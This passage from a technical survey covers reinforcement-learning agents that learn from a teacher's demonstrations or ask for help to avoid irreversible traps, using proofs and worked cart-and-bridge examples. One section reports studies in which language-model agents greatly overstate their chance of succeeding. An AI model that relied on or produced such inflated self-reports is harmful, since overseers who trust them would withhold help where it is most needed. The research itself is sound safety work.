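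where the last step uses k ≥ 2. The model undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ε/k, so there must be a pessimistic mistake on the teacher's route. Optimistic errors on that route can't be the cause, because they would raise the value. By the simulation lemma, the trace is then reasonably likely to pass through the mistake and give the learner data about it. Since the learners make only P such mistakes, the traces eventually stop.

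If the teacher gives no trace, the agent's reported value U_A is at least V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε. If U_A is too high by at most ε/k, the agent's policy is worth at least V_T − ε, which is good enough. If U_A is too high by more than ε/k, the simulation lemma implies that the agent's own run is likely to meet a ⊥ or a mistake. The learners output ⊥ at most K times and make at most M mistakes, so the agent can have only a polynomial number of these poor episodes.

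Walsh and colleagues' proof goes through six combinations of reported and real value. With V_T = 10, ε = 1 and k = 4, examples of them are:

| Report U_A | Real value V_A | Trace? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 8.1 | Yes | The agent does badly, and the trace corrects its model |
| 9.2 | 9.4 | Yes | The agent was already good enough, but the trace still corrects its model |
| 9.6 | 9.5 | No | The agent does well enough |
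| 9.4 | 9.9 | No | The agent does better than it reported |
| 12.0 | 4.0 | No | The agent does badly and learns from its own run |
| 7.0 | 3.0 | Yes | The agent learns from both the trace and its own run |

The second row shows the drawback of relying on a report. The teacher doesn't know V_A, and an agent whose policy is worth only 8.95 could also report 9.2.

As under the original lemma, the number of traces can be much larger than the number of mistakes. Using a KWIK learner helps most in noisy tasks, where an agent with only MBP learners may make millions of mistakes about a single probability, each of which could require a trace. If a KWIK learner handles the probabilities, the agent collects the observations needed to estimate them itself.

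### Blocks, berries and a wumpus

Walsh and colleagues compared three agents in two simulated environments. One used only KWIK learners and optimism, another used only MBP learners, and the third was the new KWIK-MBP agent.

The first environment was a version of the earlier blocks world, with the same reliable and unreliable actions. The agents received a penalty of 1 for every step until the blocks were stacked. They knew the possible effects but had to learn their probabilities and the preconditions, which were conjunctions of three or four literals. The teacher chose unreliable actions half the time.

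- The KWIK agent always reported a high value, so it never received a trace. It spent a very long time trying out possible preconditions.
- The MBP agent learned the preconditions from its first trace. It kept receiving traces for several more episodes because its pessimistic model stopped it from exploring the probabilities.
- The KWIK-MBP agent also learned the preconditions from one trace, and then explored the probabilities by itself. It learned them faster than the MBP agent, because it tried the actions it was unsure about instead of watching the teacher repeat familiar ones.

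Two exceptions occurred in the KWIK-MBP agent's 30 trials, with extra traces in episodes 5 and 19. Walsh and colleagues explain that an unlucky run of outcomes can make the estimate of the agent's value too low, so the teacher steps in. A few such cases are to be expected because the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − δ.

The second environment was a variant of Wumpus World, a standard test problem in which an agent hunts a monster. It had five locations in a row and a wumpus that moved at random. The agent could move, shoot arrows and pick berries, and both arrows and berries were unlimited. A live wumpus gave a reward of −5, and picking a berry gave a reward of 2. The chance of a kill depended on the positions of the agent and the wumpus, so there were many combinations to learn. The teacher hunted perfectly but ignored the berries.

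The KWIK agent spent most of its time on fruitless exploration. The MBP agent soon learned from the teacher to hunt but rarely discovered the berries. The KWIK-MBP agent used a KWIK learner for rewards and an MBP learner for transitions, which predicted "no change" wherever it had little data. The agent explored the rewards first and found the berries, but did not find the right places to shoot from. Its report then fell sharply, because its model contained nothing better than picking berries, and the teacher began to give traces in some trials. The traces started in episode 2 and tailed off by about episode 10. The agent eventually both killed the wumpus and picked berries, and its average reward overtook the MBP agent's between episodes 5 and 10.

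This result is good evidence that the two sources of data can complement each other, since neither the teacher nor an exploring agent found the whole policy alone. But Walsh and colleagues, not the agent, decided in advance which parts of the task were too hard to explore. They assigned the transition probabilities to the MBP learner because exploring every combination would have taken too long, even though the probabilities were KWIK-learnable in principle.

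Like the 2010 experiments, the blocks-world comparison didn't include an exploring agent that began with a demonstration. This is a weakness because such an agent might have done nearly as well as the KWIK-MBP agent.

### Watching instead of asking

Because an agent may be unable to report a value, Walsh and colleagues describe a teacher who watches the agent for m episodes from a fixed starting state before deciding whether to give a trace. Meanwhile, the agent learns what it can by itself. The part of the environment it can learn this way with a polynomial number of poor steps is called the zone of tractable exploration. Walsh and colleagues named it after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development". The zone depends on the environment, the agent's prior knowledge and its learners.

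The waiting time m covers all the episodes that exploration of the zone might spoil, plus the further episodes the teacher needs to estimate V_A to within ε/k. The teacher gives a trace if this estimate is below V_T − ((k − 1)/k)ε. This version needs k ≥ 4 because the agent's model may overvalue its policy by ε/k and the teacher may underestimate the policy by another ε/k. When the teacher gives a trace, U_T is therefore guaranteed to be at least (k − 3)ε/k below V_T, and this gap must be at least ε/k for the trace to be useful.

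Watching can take a long time. *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) uses the same count of observations as for the cart's gate, (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ), which applies to any quantity between 0 and 1. If an episode's total reward ranges from 0 to 20, estimating it to within 0.25 with 95% confidence takes about 11,800 episodes. If the total ranges only from 9 to 11, about 120 are enough. Exploration takes additional time, and the agent may have to wait this long for every trace.

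Human teachers have had trouble judging a learner by watching it. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), a teacher trained a simulated car without seeing how confident its program was in its choices. After 500 demonstrations the car tended to drive on the empty left shoulder of the road, and after 600 it tended to drive in the centre lane. Its policy stabilised only after about 1,100 demonstrations, and the teacher found it hard to tell when to stop.

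A teacher needs less observation if it makes assumptions about what kinds of learner there are. In *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), the teacher sees one earlier run by the same learner in a different environment and infers what the learner can do. It then estimates how much reward the learner would earn after each available demonstration, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward minus the cost of showing it.

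The teacher in Walsh and colleagues' protocol makes no such choice, because it always follows its own policy. Walsh and Goschin argue that this is often a poor way to teach. A good billiards player sets up easy shots, so a beginner watching one rarely sees a difficult shot. To teach a conjunction, the teacher could instead demonstrate a success in which only the required facts are true. A learner that crosses out false literals would then learn the exact rule from one example, when it might otherwise need up to n. This works only if the teacher can bring about that situation in the environment.

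### When the teacher or the report is wrong

The proof assumes that the teacher knows V_T exactly. With ε = 1 and k = 4, suppose the teacher's policy is optimal and worth 10, but the teacher believes it is worth 11. The threshold is then 10.25, so an agent with a perfect model reports 10 and still receives a trace in every episode. If the teacher believes the policy is worth only 8, the threshold drops to 7.25, and an agent whose policy is worth nearly 3 less than the teacher's may never get help. A person who steers a robot or stacks blocks probably has no such number in mind. Walsh and colleagues mention that the agent could instead report its probability of reaching the goal, which a person could judge more easily.

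The agent's report also has to reflect what the agent has learned. Walsh and colleagues' agent meets this requirement because its planner computes the report from the same model that guides its actions. The report may be far too high at first, but the agent corrects the model after each failure, which lowers the report.

Language-model agents can estimate their chance of success, but recent tests suggest that a teacher should not rely on these estimates. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models estimate their chances on 100 programming tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of them, but its average estimate before starting was 99%. With ε = 0.2 and k = 2, a teacher that solved 90% of such tasks would give a demonstration only if the agent's estimate was below 80%, so it would almost never help this agent.

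Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate wouldn't solve the problem, because the estimates hardly distinguished the tasks a model would solve from those it would fail. When we compare a random solved task with a random failed one, the estimates the models made before starting work were higher for the solved task 53% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Other tests found the same bias in varying degrees. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested three families of models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though newer Claude models appeared to overestimate less. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that work through the command line. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another, and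 the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. A teacher who trusted the agents' own estimates would most often neglect the weaker agent, which needs more help.

Some training methods for language models avoid the problem by measuring performance directly. In *Generalist Meets Specialists* (2026), a model first learns by reinforcement learning, and a teacher then demonstrates only the questions on which the model's average reward is still below 0.8. This threshold doesn't depend on the teacher's performance, so a separate filter discards demonstrations that don't meet the required standard. *BREAD* (2025) uses parts of an expert's solution when all of the model's own attempts at a problem fail. In one batch of 256 problems, the model failed all eight attempts on nearly half. Measuring performance is practical in these cases because a model can easily attempt the same question many times.

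Physical exploration can be far more expensive, and the protocol has no safeguard against the kind of fatal attempt that Abbeel and Ng feared for their helicopter. Suppose the cart has never tried a bridge that its teacher knows will collapse. The cart's learner outputs ⊥, so the cart assumes the maximum reward and reports a high value. The teacher therefore gives no trace, and the cart drives onto the bridge.

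## Asking the teacher before acting when mistakes cannot be undone

The cart drives onto the bridge because its planner responds to ⊥ by trying the bridge. It could ask the teacher instead. Asking matters most in environments with traps, where no learner can be sure of doing well without outside information.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the cart again chooses each day between a road worth 0.5 and an untried bridge worth 1 if it holds, but nobody can replace the cart after a crash, so it earns nothing from the day the bridge collapses. While it is unknown whether the bridge will hold, the cart can choose only the day of its first crossing. The table gives its regret over 1,000 days compared with the best policy.

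| First crossing | Loss if the bridge holds | Loss if the bridge collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Day 501 | 250 | 250 |
| Never | 500 | 0 |

The two losses always add up to 500, because the cart loses 0.5 for each day before its first crossing if the bridge holds, and 0.5 for each day from then on if it collapses. Choosing the day at random doesn't help. The cart observes the same things in both worlds until it crosses, so the random day has the same distribution in both, and the expected losses still add up to 500. The cart must then lose at least 250 on average in at least one of the worlds. Over T days, that loss is at least T/4, so the regret grows in proportion to time and the average daily loss does not shrink toward zero.

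*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) makes the same argument with two environments that differ only in which of two actions leads to the trap. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls its version the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

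Most guarantees for exploring agents do not address mistakes that cannot be undone. Some hold only if the agent can recover from any mistake or is reset regularly. Others are based only on how well the agent does from its current situation, so an agent in a trap counts as successful if it does as well as possible in that trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by this measure in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

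Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general theorem about agents whose performance is guaranteed to approach the best still available to them in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has not tried lately might have become better. As long as its prospects don't approach the maximum possible reward, every event therefore either happens at some point or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. This means the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could no longer destroy itself.

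### What a question adds

A query can solve the cart's problem if the teacher knows whether the bridge holds and takes the better route. The cart queries the teacher on the first morning, copies the teacher's choice and loses nothing.

But if the teacher takes the road whether or not the bridge holds, its answer contains no information about the bridge. The cart can still match the teacher, but it loses 0.5 a day compared with the best policy if the bridge holds. A guarantee for an agent that asks must therefore either compare the agent with the teacher or assume that the teacher's behaviour gives some information about the best policy.

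The two uses of ⊥ also produce different data. An R-max agent tries the unfamiliar action and sees the result. An agent that asks lets the teacher choose and sees only the result of the teacher's action, so it may never learn what an action the teacher avoids would have done. This is an advantage if the avoided action leads to a trap, but a loss otherwise. A bound on the number of ⊥ answers limits the number of risky trials for the R-max agent and the number of questions for the agent that asks.

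### Asking for a trial run

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the learner instead specifies a policy and requests a rollout, a recorded run of that policy. For example, it could request a rollout of the cart crossing the bridge, and that single rollout would show what happens.

This helper must be able to carry out whatever the learner proposes without putting the learner in a trap, for instance by using an accurate simulator or a spare cart. That would be hard to arrange for surgery or a spacecraft. The helper doesn't need to know a good policy, or even a safe one.

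The algorithm requests rollouts only when it needs them. After T steps, it has requested only on the order of log T rollout steps, and its "active regret" is of order √T. Ortner explains in *Structured and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, a report on the project that led to the paper, that active regret counts each rollout step as one on which the learner earned nothing. A learner therefore can't make its regret look small by asking for endless rollouts. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and the natural logarithm of T is about 14, although the bounds also contain constants.

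The result covers a large class of finite-state environments with traps, but the guarantee is weaker for some than for others because, as Plaut and colleagues note, the regret bound includes a parameter that depends on the environment. In illustrative grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-max and UCRL, another optimistic algorithm. This is not surprising, since neither can ask for information and both are meant for environments without traps.

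### A safe teacher who is sometimes right

At each step, Kosoy's agent either acts itself or delegates to the teacher, an action Kosoy writes as ⊥. When it delegates, the teacher acts in its place, and the agent then observes the teacher's action and the next state.

The teacher must meet two conditions in every state. First, it never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. Second, its probability of taking a long-run optimal action is greater than a fixed value ε. The rest of the time, it may choose badly as long as it meets the first condition. Kosoy calls such a teacher "ε-sane".

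The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes both how the environment works and how the teacher behaves in it. The agent knows the reward of each state. It then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
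2. Before each step, it checks the action that this policy recommends against all the remaining hypotheses. If the teacher would sometimes take the action under every one of them, the agent takes it.
3. If the teacher would never take the action under at least one remaining hypothesis, the agent delegates the step.
4. After each step, the agent updates its beliefs and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

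If the agent discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval taking any action that passes the check. If no action passes, it delegates to the teacher.

The check works because the teacher never enters a trap, so any action the teacher sometimes takes is safe. The agent doesn't need to know what the danger would be.

Suppose the cart assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. In the first, the bridge holds and the teacher crosses it on 5% of days. In the second, the bridge collapses and the teacher never crosses. When the cart draws the first hypothesis, it plans to cross, but the second hypothesis fails the check, so it delegates. If the teacher crosses, that refutes the second hypothesis, and the cart crosses by itself from then on. If the teacher keeps taking the road, the probability of the first hypothesis gradually falls. With η = 0.01, the cart discards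 it after 90 delegated days without a crossing. A teacher who does cross on 5% of days has only about a 1% chance of going that long without crossing.

This lets the agent outperform its teacher. A teacher who crosses on 5% of days earns 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525 a day on average. Once the cart has seen the teacher cross, it earns 1 a day, because it can repeat the teacher's best action instead of the teacher's usual one. In Kosoy's own example, every action is safe, so a teacher who picks actions at random meets both conditions if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated would do no better than random, so the agent has to use its observations of the environment to decide which action is best.

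If nothing else changes, Kosoy's bound on total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The bound on the number of delegations, which holds with high probability, grows as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound becomes 1,000 times larger, so the bound on average loss per step falls to a tenth of what it was. The delegation bound becomes only 10 times larger. Regret here is measured against the optimal policy from the first step, so it includes any losses from traps.

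The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree enough about what the teacher might do, so it learns from seeing what the teacher does. Kosoy shows that the average information gain per delegation is at least of order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). For the cart this is about 1,400, ignoring a constant factor, although 90 are enough.

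The agent isn't perfectly safe, because it discards unlikely hypotheses and may discard the true one. If it kept them all, it would have to delegate whenever there was the slightest doubt. Kosoy bounds the probability of discarding the true hypothesis by η(N − 1), which is 9% for ten hypotheses and η = 0.01. The agent uses a smaller η for longer horizons, which reduces this risk, but the programmer has to choose the horizon in advance.

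The conditions on the teacher are also demanding because they apply in every state, including those where the teacher has no experience. *More precise regret bound for DRL*, a forum post on the same approach, relaxes this requirement by designating some states as "uncorrupt". The teacher has to behave well only in these states, and must never take an action that could lead out of them.

### Planning for the worst case

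Kosoy assumes finitely many states and hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2020) drop both assumptions in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their environment can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the agent may never see the same situation twice. The agent has two countable, possibly infinite lists of models, one for the world and one for the teacher. Each list must contain the true model, and the agent updates its belief in each model by Bayes' rule.

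To choose an action, the agent selects world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then computes the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. Suppose the cart gives 90% probability to a model in which the bridge holds, 8% to one in which it collapses, and 2% to various others. With β = 0.95, the cart considers both of the main models. Crossing is then worth almost nothing in the worst case and the road is worth 0.5, so it takes the road. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and crosses.

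An agent this cautious would never find out on its own that the bridge holds, so it needs a rule for when to ask the teacher. Before each step, it draws one world-model and one teacher-model at random according to its beliefs, and computes how much reward the teacher would get if both were true. It asks the teacher when this reward exceeds the worst-case value of its own plan by more than a random positive amount, for instance one drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

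With β = 0.95, the cart's own plan is worth 0.5. Suppose the cart believes there is a 40% chance that the teacher crosses the bridge and a 60% chance that the teacher takes the road. The probability that it draws both the model in which the bridge holds and the teacher-model that crosses is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The teacher's value is then 1, which is 0.5 more than the cart's, and the random amount is below 0.5 a quarter of the time. The cart therefore asks on about 0.36 × 0.25 = 9% of days. If the teacher crosses and the bridge holds, the cart can rule out the collapse model and will cross by itself. If the teacher keeps taking the road, the cart comes to expect this and asks less often.

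Cohen and Hutter prove three main results.

- With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is in the limit at least as high as the teacher's.
- With probability 1, the probability that the agent asks tends to 0.
- If β is close enough to 1, the agent very probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Either the teacher causes it first, or it never happens.

The last result applies to any event simple enough that a world-model on the agent's list checks for it. Nobody needs to describe the event to the agent or even know about it. To prove the result, Cohen and Hutter consider a model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can make the zero-reward model less likely relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the zero-reward model in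 its set. Any plan that causes the event is then worth zero in the worst case, so the agent chooses another plan or asks the teacher.

The proof also has to show that the true model's own probability does not collapse through bad luck, and it uses the same kind of fair-game argument as Abbeel and Ng's proof for linear systems. The chance that this probability ever falls to 1/c of its initial value is at most 1/c. If w is the agent's initial belief in the alarming model, it follows that the agent respects the precedent with probability at least

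1 − (1 − β)/w.

Suppose the agent initially gives the true model a probability of one in a million, and the alarming model a thousandth of that, so w = 10⁻⁹. For a 99% guarantee, 1 − β can be at most 10⁻¹¹, so the agent has to plan for almost every model it can imagine. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the teacher act alone for a while first. If this raises the true model's probability to one half, the alarming model's rises to 1 in 2,000, and 1 − β can be as large as 5 × 10⁻⁶. Demonstrations beforehand therefore let the agent keep the same guarantee while planning for far fewer models, even though it can still ask questions later.

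The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent is also less likely to make harmless discoveries. Once the teacher has caused an event, the theorem no longer applies to that event. For example, if a cart's teacher has once driven through a flooded street, the theorem doesn't protect the cart from later floods unless they count as different events.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never take an action that the teacher would never take, as long as the agent's models can detect such actions. It can still outperform the teacher by choosing among the teacher's actions, as Kosoy's agent does. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the teacher flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. But Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that the agent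 will match the teacher's performance, whereas Kosoy's agent reaches optimal performance under stronger assumptions.

### Asking in order to learn, and asking in order to imitate

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose as an alternative to reckless exploration, defers to the teacher to learn about the world. It estimates how much its beliefs would change if it let the teacher act for periods of various lengths, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. The pessimistic agent instead asks for help when the teacher might earn considerably more reward than the agent can safely earn itself, so it has little reason to ask about things that would not affect the reward.

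Mentee shares the pessimistic agent's two guarantees in the limit, on performance and on requests to the teacher, but not its guarantee about unprecedented events, which depends on worst-case planning. In a simple simulated environment with traps and a weak teacher, Mentee did better than both its teacher and existing agents designed to approach optimal performance.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, describes a learner that has no reward and tries only to act as the teacher would. The learner keeps several plausible models of the teacher and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. It asks the teacher with the remaining probability. For example, if three models give the road probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and give the bridge the rest, the learner takes the road with probability 0.7 and the bridge with probability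 0.1, and asks with probability 0.2. It asks less often as the models come to agree. The main result is an upper bound on how likely an event can become with the learner acting, if that event would have been unlikely with the teacher in control throughout. The learner doesn't need to know which events are dangerous, but it has no reward to help it improve on the teacher.

### Asking compared with being watched

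In all these methods, the agent decides when it needs help. A teacher could instead watch and take over when the agent is about to make a mistake. This would protect an agent that is confidently wrong, but the teacher would have to watch constantly and react before the cart reaches the bridge.

Cohen and Hutter also note that a watching teacher may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions. We might still trust the same teacher never to carry out such a sequence, because it is too complicated to perform by accident. For example, a driver may not know that a certain series of turns leads to an unstable slope, but may never drive that way anyway. In that case, an agent is safer asking what the driver would do than relying on the driver to warn it.

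The advantage is smaller when the agent has already brought the teacher somewhere unfamiliar, since a driver who takes over halfway along the slope can't rely on habit. Asking also protects the agent only if it notices that it should ask. Kosoy's agent and Cohen and Hutter's agent are sure to notice because one of their hypotheses is assumed to be true. A practical agent can't count on that assumption, so it needs some kind of novelty detector.

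Some agents ask for help only after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm that has pushed an object out of reach can ask a supervisor to reset the environment. The method assumes that the agent can ask whether a state is reversible, and that an optimal policy never needs to leave the part of the environment connected to the start. Relying on resets suits a laboratory, where someone can put the object back, but a reset can't repair a collapsed bridge or an injured patient.

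### How much the guarantees are worth

Cohen and Hutter's first two results concern only the limit, so they don't bound how long the agent takes to reach the teacher's level or how often it asks before then. If the probability of asking fell as 1/t, the agent would ask about 14 times in a million steps, and if it fell as 1/√t, about 2,000 times. Both rates are consistent with the theorem, and in both cases the total grows without limit. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they would prefer finite bounds. But they say that, as far as they know, nobody has found finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, and that traps make regret bounds impossible there.

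Kosoy does provide rates, but for a finite list of hypotheses, and the regret bound grows roughly as N to the power 1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. If the cart is unsure about 20 independent yes-or-no facts, N is about a million and N to the power 1.5 is about a billion. Ignoring the bound's other factors, the horizon would have to exceed 10³⁶ steps before the bound ruled out losing the entire reward. Like the earlier bound on demonstrations, this is a worst-case figure, and the agent may learn much faster in practice. Kosoy states the bound in terms of hypotheses and leaves a version in terms of states and actions to future work, although Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as linear in the number of states.

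Computation is also a difficulty. Kosoy's agent must go through its whole list at every step, and exact Bayesian updating is intractable for the very general model classes that Cohen and Hutter have in mind. They concede that their agent is practical only when the class is very simple, but hope that tractable approximations will preserve its properties. That is possible, but the theorem on precedents depends on keeping very improbable models in the set, and an approximation is likely to drop those models first.

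Plaut and colleagues object that the reward guarantees in this line of work by Cohen and Hutter are relative to the agent's earlier errors. The first result compares the agent and the teacher from the same history, so an agent that has wrecked the cart is compared with a teacher whose cart is also wrecked. The theorem on precedents partly answers this objection because it covers wrecking the cart. If the teacher would not do it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. However, the guarantee depends on the agent's initial belief in the corresponding alarming model. If 1 − β is 10⁻⁸ and that belief is 10⁻⁹, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Kosoy's regret bound counts all losses from the beginning, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

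Both Kosoy and Maillard et al. avoid the weakness only for finite state spaces, where an agent with enough time could ask for help in every state. A cart with cameras almost never sees the same scene twice, so it needs an assumption that lets it apply an answer from one scene to the next. Plaut et al. obtain regret and query guarantees for infinite state spaces by assuming local generalization, meaning that the teacher's action in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one.

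## How many requests for help a large state space requires

A cart with ten sensors, each with 100 possible readings, has 10²⁰ possible states. At one state per second, it would visit fewer than one in a hundred billion of them in 30 years. Nearly every state it entered would be new, so if it asked for help in each new state, it would ask almost constantly. Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bounds of Kosoy and of Maillard et al. grow in proportion to the number of states, so those guarantees are of little use here.

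### Applying one answer to nearby states

To make local generalization precise, Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers, so that a state is a point in n-dimensional space and ‖s − s′‖ is the straight-line distance between two states. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s does not cause a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable error, and let π_T(s) be the teacher's action in s. The assumption is then that, for some constant L and all states s and s′,

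|μ(s, π_T(s)) − μ(s, π_T(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

Both terms measure safety in s, the first for the teacher's own choice in s and the second for copying the teacher's choice from s′. Suppose the cart's state is the river level, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L = 1. If the teacher crosses the bridge at level 0.30 and the cart copies this at 0.31, the cart's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is at most 0.01 lower than if it had asked the teacher again.

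In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so a doctor's answer about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the inequality could fail for a description that includes size as a single number. Plaut and colleagues reply that the two spots would then not really be similar, and that a better description would place them far apart. That is reasonable, but someone still has to find such a measure of distance. The agent needs only the distance from its present state to the nearest relevant state it has asked about, and doesn't need to know L or the description.

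If the teacher always chooses the safest action, local generalization follows from the more familiar assumption that moving from s to s′ changes the safety of any fixed action by at most L‖s − s′‖. The action the teacher chooses in s′ is the safest one there, so in s it is at most 2L‖s − s′‖ less safe than the safest action.

### Why the total risk has to vanish

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first studied safety without any other reward. Their agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities μ at each step. A cart that is 99.9% safe each day has an average daily regret of only 0.001 compared with a perfectly safe teacher, but it has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days. A small average regret therefore does not make catastrophe unlikely over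 a long run.

Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. Their conference slides define regret as the expected difference between the logarithms of the teacher's and the agent's products, while the 2024 version of the paper uses the difference between the products themselves. The total risk can't shrink during a run, but an agent that expects a longer run can be more careful from the start. Over 1,000 days, a daily risk of 1 in 100,000 leaves a 99% chance of survival.

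The agent never observes μ. One successful crossing doesn't show how safe the bridge was, so the agent learns only from the teacher's answers. Plaut and colleagues presented this work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

### What no agent can do

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the teacher's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then for any agent whose rate of asking for help goes to zero, there are problems in which a catastrophe becomes almost certain as T grows, although the teacher never causes one. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the states in advance.

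In one such problem, the river levels are divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss in each decides whether the road or the bridge is safe. The risk of the wrong choice rises from zero at the edges of a section to L/(2f) in the middle. It never changes faster than L allows, so local generalization holds. An answer in one section provides no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

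The number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and T. With too few sections, the agent can ask in all of them. With T sections, each mistake carries too little risk, and for L = 1 even an agent that is always wrong has at least a 60% chance of surviving. The proof uses the square root of the product of T and the number of questions. For T = 1 million steps and 1,000 questions, that gives about 31,600 sections, and the agent never asks in at least 97% of them. In those sections, about half of its guesses are wrong, and a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 126,000. Over roughly 480,000 wrong guesses, the chance of survival falls to about 2%. With 100 million steps and 10,000 questions, the chance of survival is about 4 in a million.

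A simple policy is not enough either if local generalization fails. Suppose the teacher takes the road at every river level except in one very narrow band, and any departure from the teacher's choice is fatal. An agent must ask at almost every level to find the band, much as a KWIK learner must answer ⊥ for nearly every setting of a lock. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, the problem can be impossible even when the policy class is simple and the states are well spread.

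### Policies simple enough to learn

Now suppose the teacher crosses the bridge below some river level and takes the road above it. For problems like this, with one-dimensional states and a teacher whose choice changes only a few times, Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm. It divides the range into small buckets. The agent asks the teacher once in each bucket it enters and repeats that answer there. After the agent has used a bucket a set number of times, the algorithm splits it in half, and the agent asks again in any half without an answer. The agent can go wrong only in buckets where the teacher's choice changes, which are few. With L = 1, a range of 0 to 1 and a single change, one choice of bucket size gives a bound of 158,000 questions and a total added risk of 0.4% over a million steps.

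For states with more dimensions, Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher's policy belongs to a class the agent knows, and that one of two conditions holds:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the best possible mistake bound when an adversary chooses the states.
- The class has a finite VC dimension and the states are "smooth". The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which policies from the class can produce every combination of two actions. Smoothness means that no set of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution.

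The river-level policies have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them takes the road at a low level and the bridge at a higher one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick a level between the highest known crossing and the lowest known use of the road, where the learner has to guess. Smoothness stops the adversary from always picking levels in this ever-narrower gap. With σ = 0.1, levels that make up 1% of the baseline can occur at most 10% of the time.

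These conditions are also standard for online learning without catastrophes, so the results show that a teacher and local generalization are enough to make such learning safe in the long run.

### A learner that proposes and a check that asks

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues generalise the method to use any suitable online learner as its default. In their concrete version, the default learner keeps a finite list of weighted policies that approximates the whole class. It proposes an action at random, with probabilities given by the weights. At each step, it also asks the teacher with probability k/T, and multiplies the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer by about 0.37. These random questions, about k in total, train the learner. A learner that would make at most m mistakes if it saw every answer makes at most mT/k on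 average when it sees only a fraction k/T of them.

Before taking a proposed action, the agent finds the nearest stored state in which the teacher chose that action. If that state is farther away than ε, the agent asks the teacher, follows the answer and stores it. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Suppose ε = 0.001 and the learner proposes crossing the bridge at level 0.3000. The agent crosses if it has a stored crossing at 0.2995, but asks for help if the nearest stored crossing is at 0.2900. A stored use of the road at 0.3001 does not count, because it is not evidence that crossing the bridge is safe.

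The safety guarantee needs both the learner and the check. The learner keeps wrong actions rare, but without the check a single one could be fatal. The check limits the risk that each wrong action adds to at most Lε. With the check alone, the agent might be wrong at every step, for a total risk of up to TLε. Making that total small would require ε to be well below 1/T, and the agent might then have to ask for help at almost every step.

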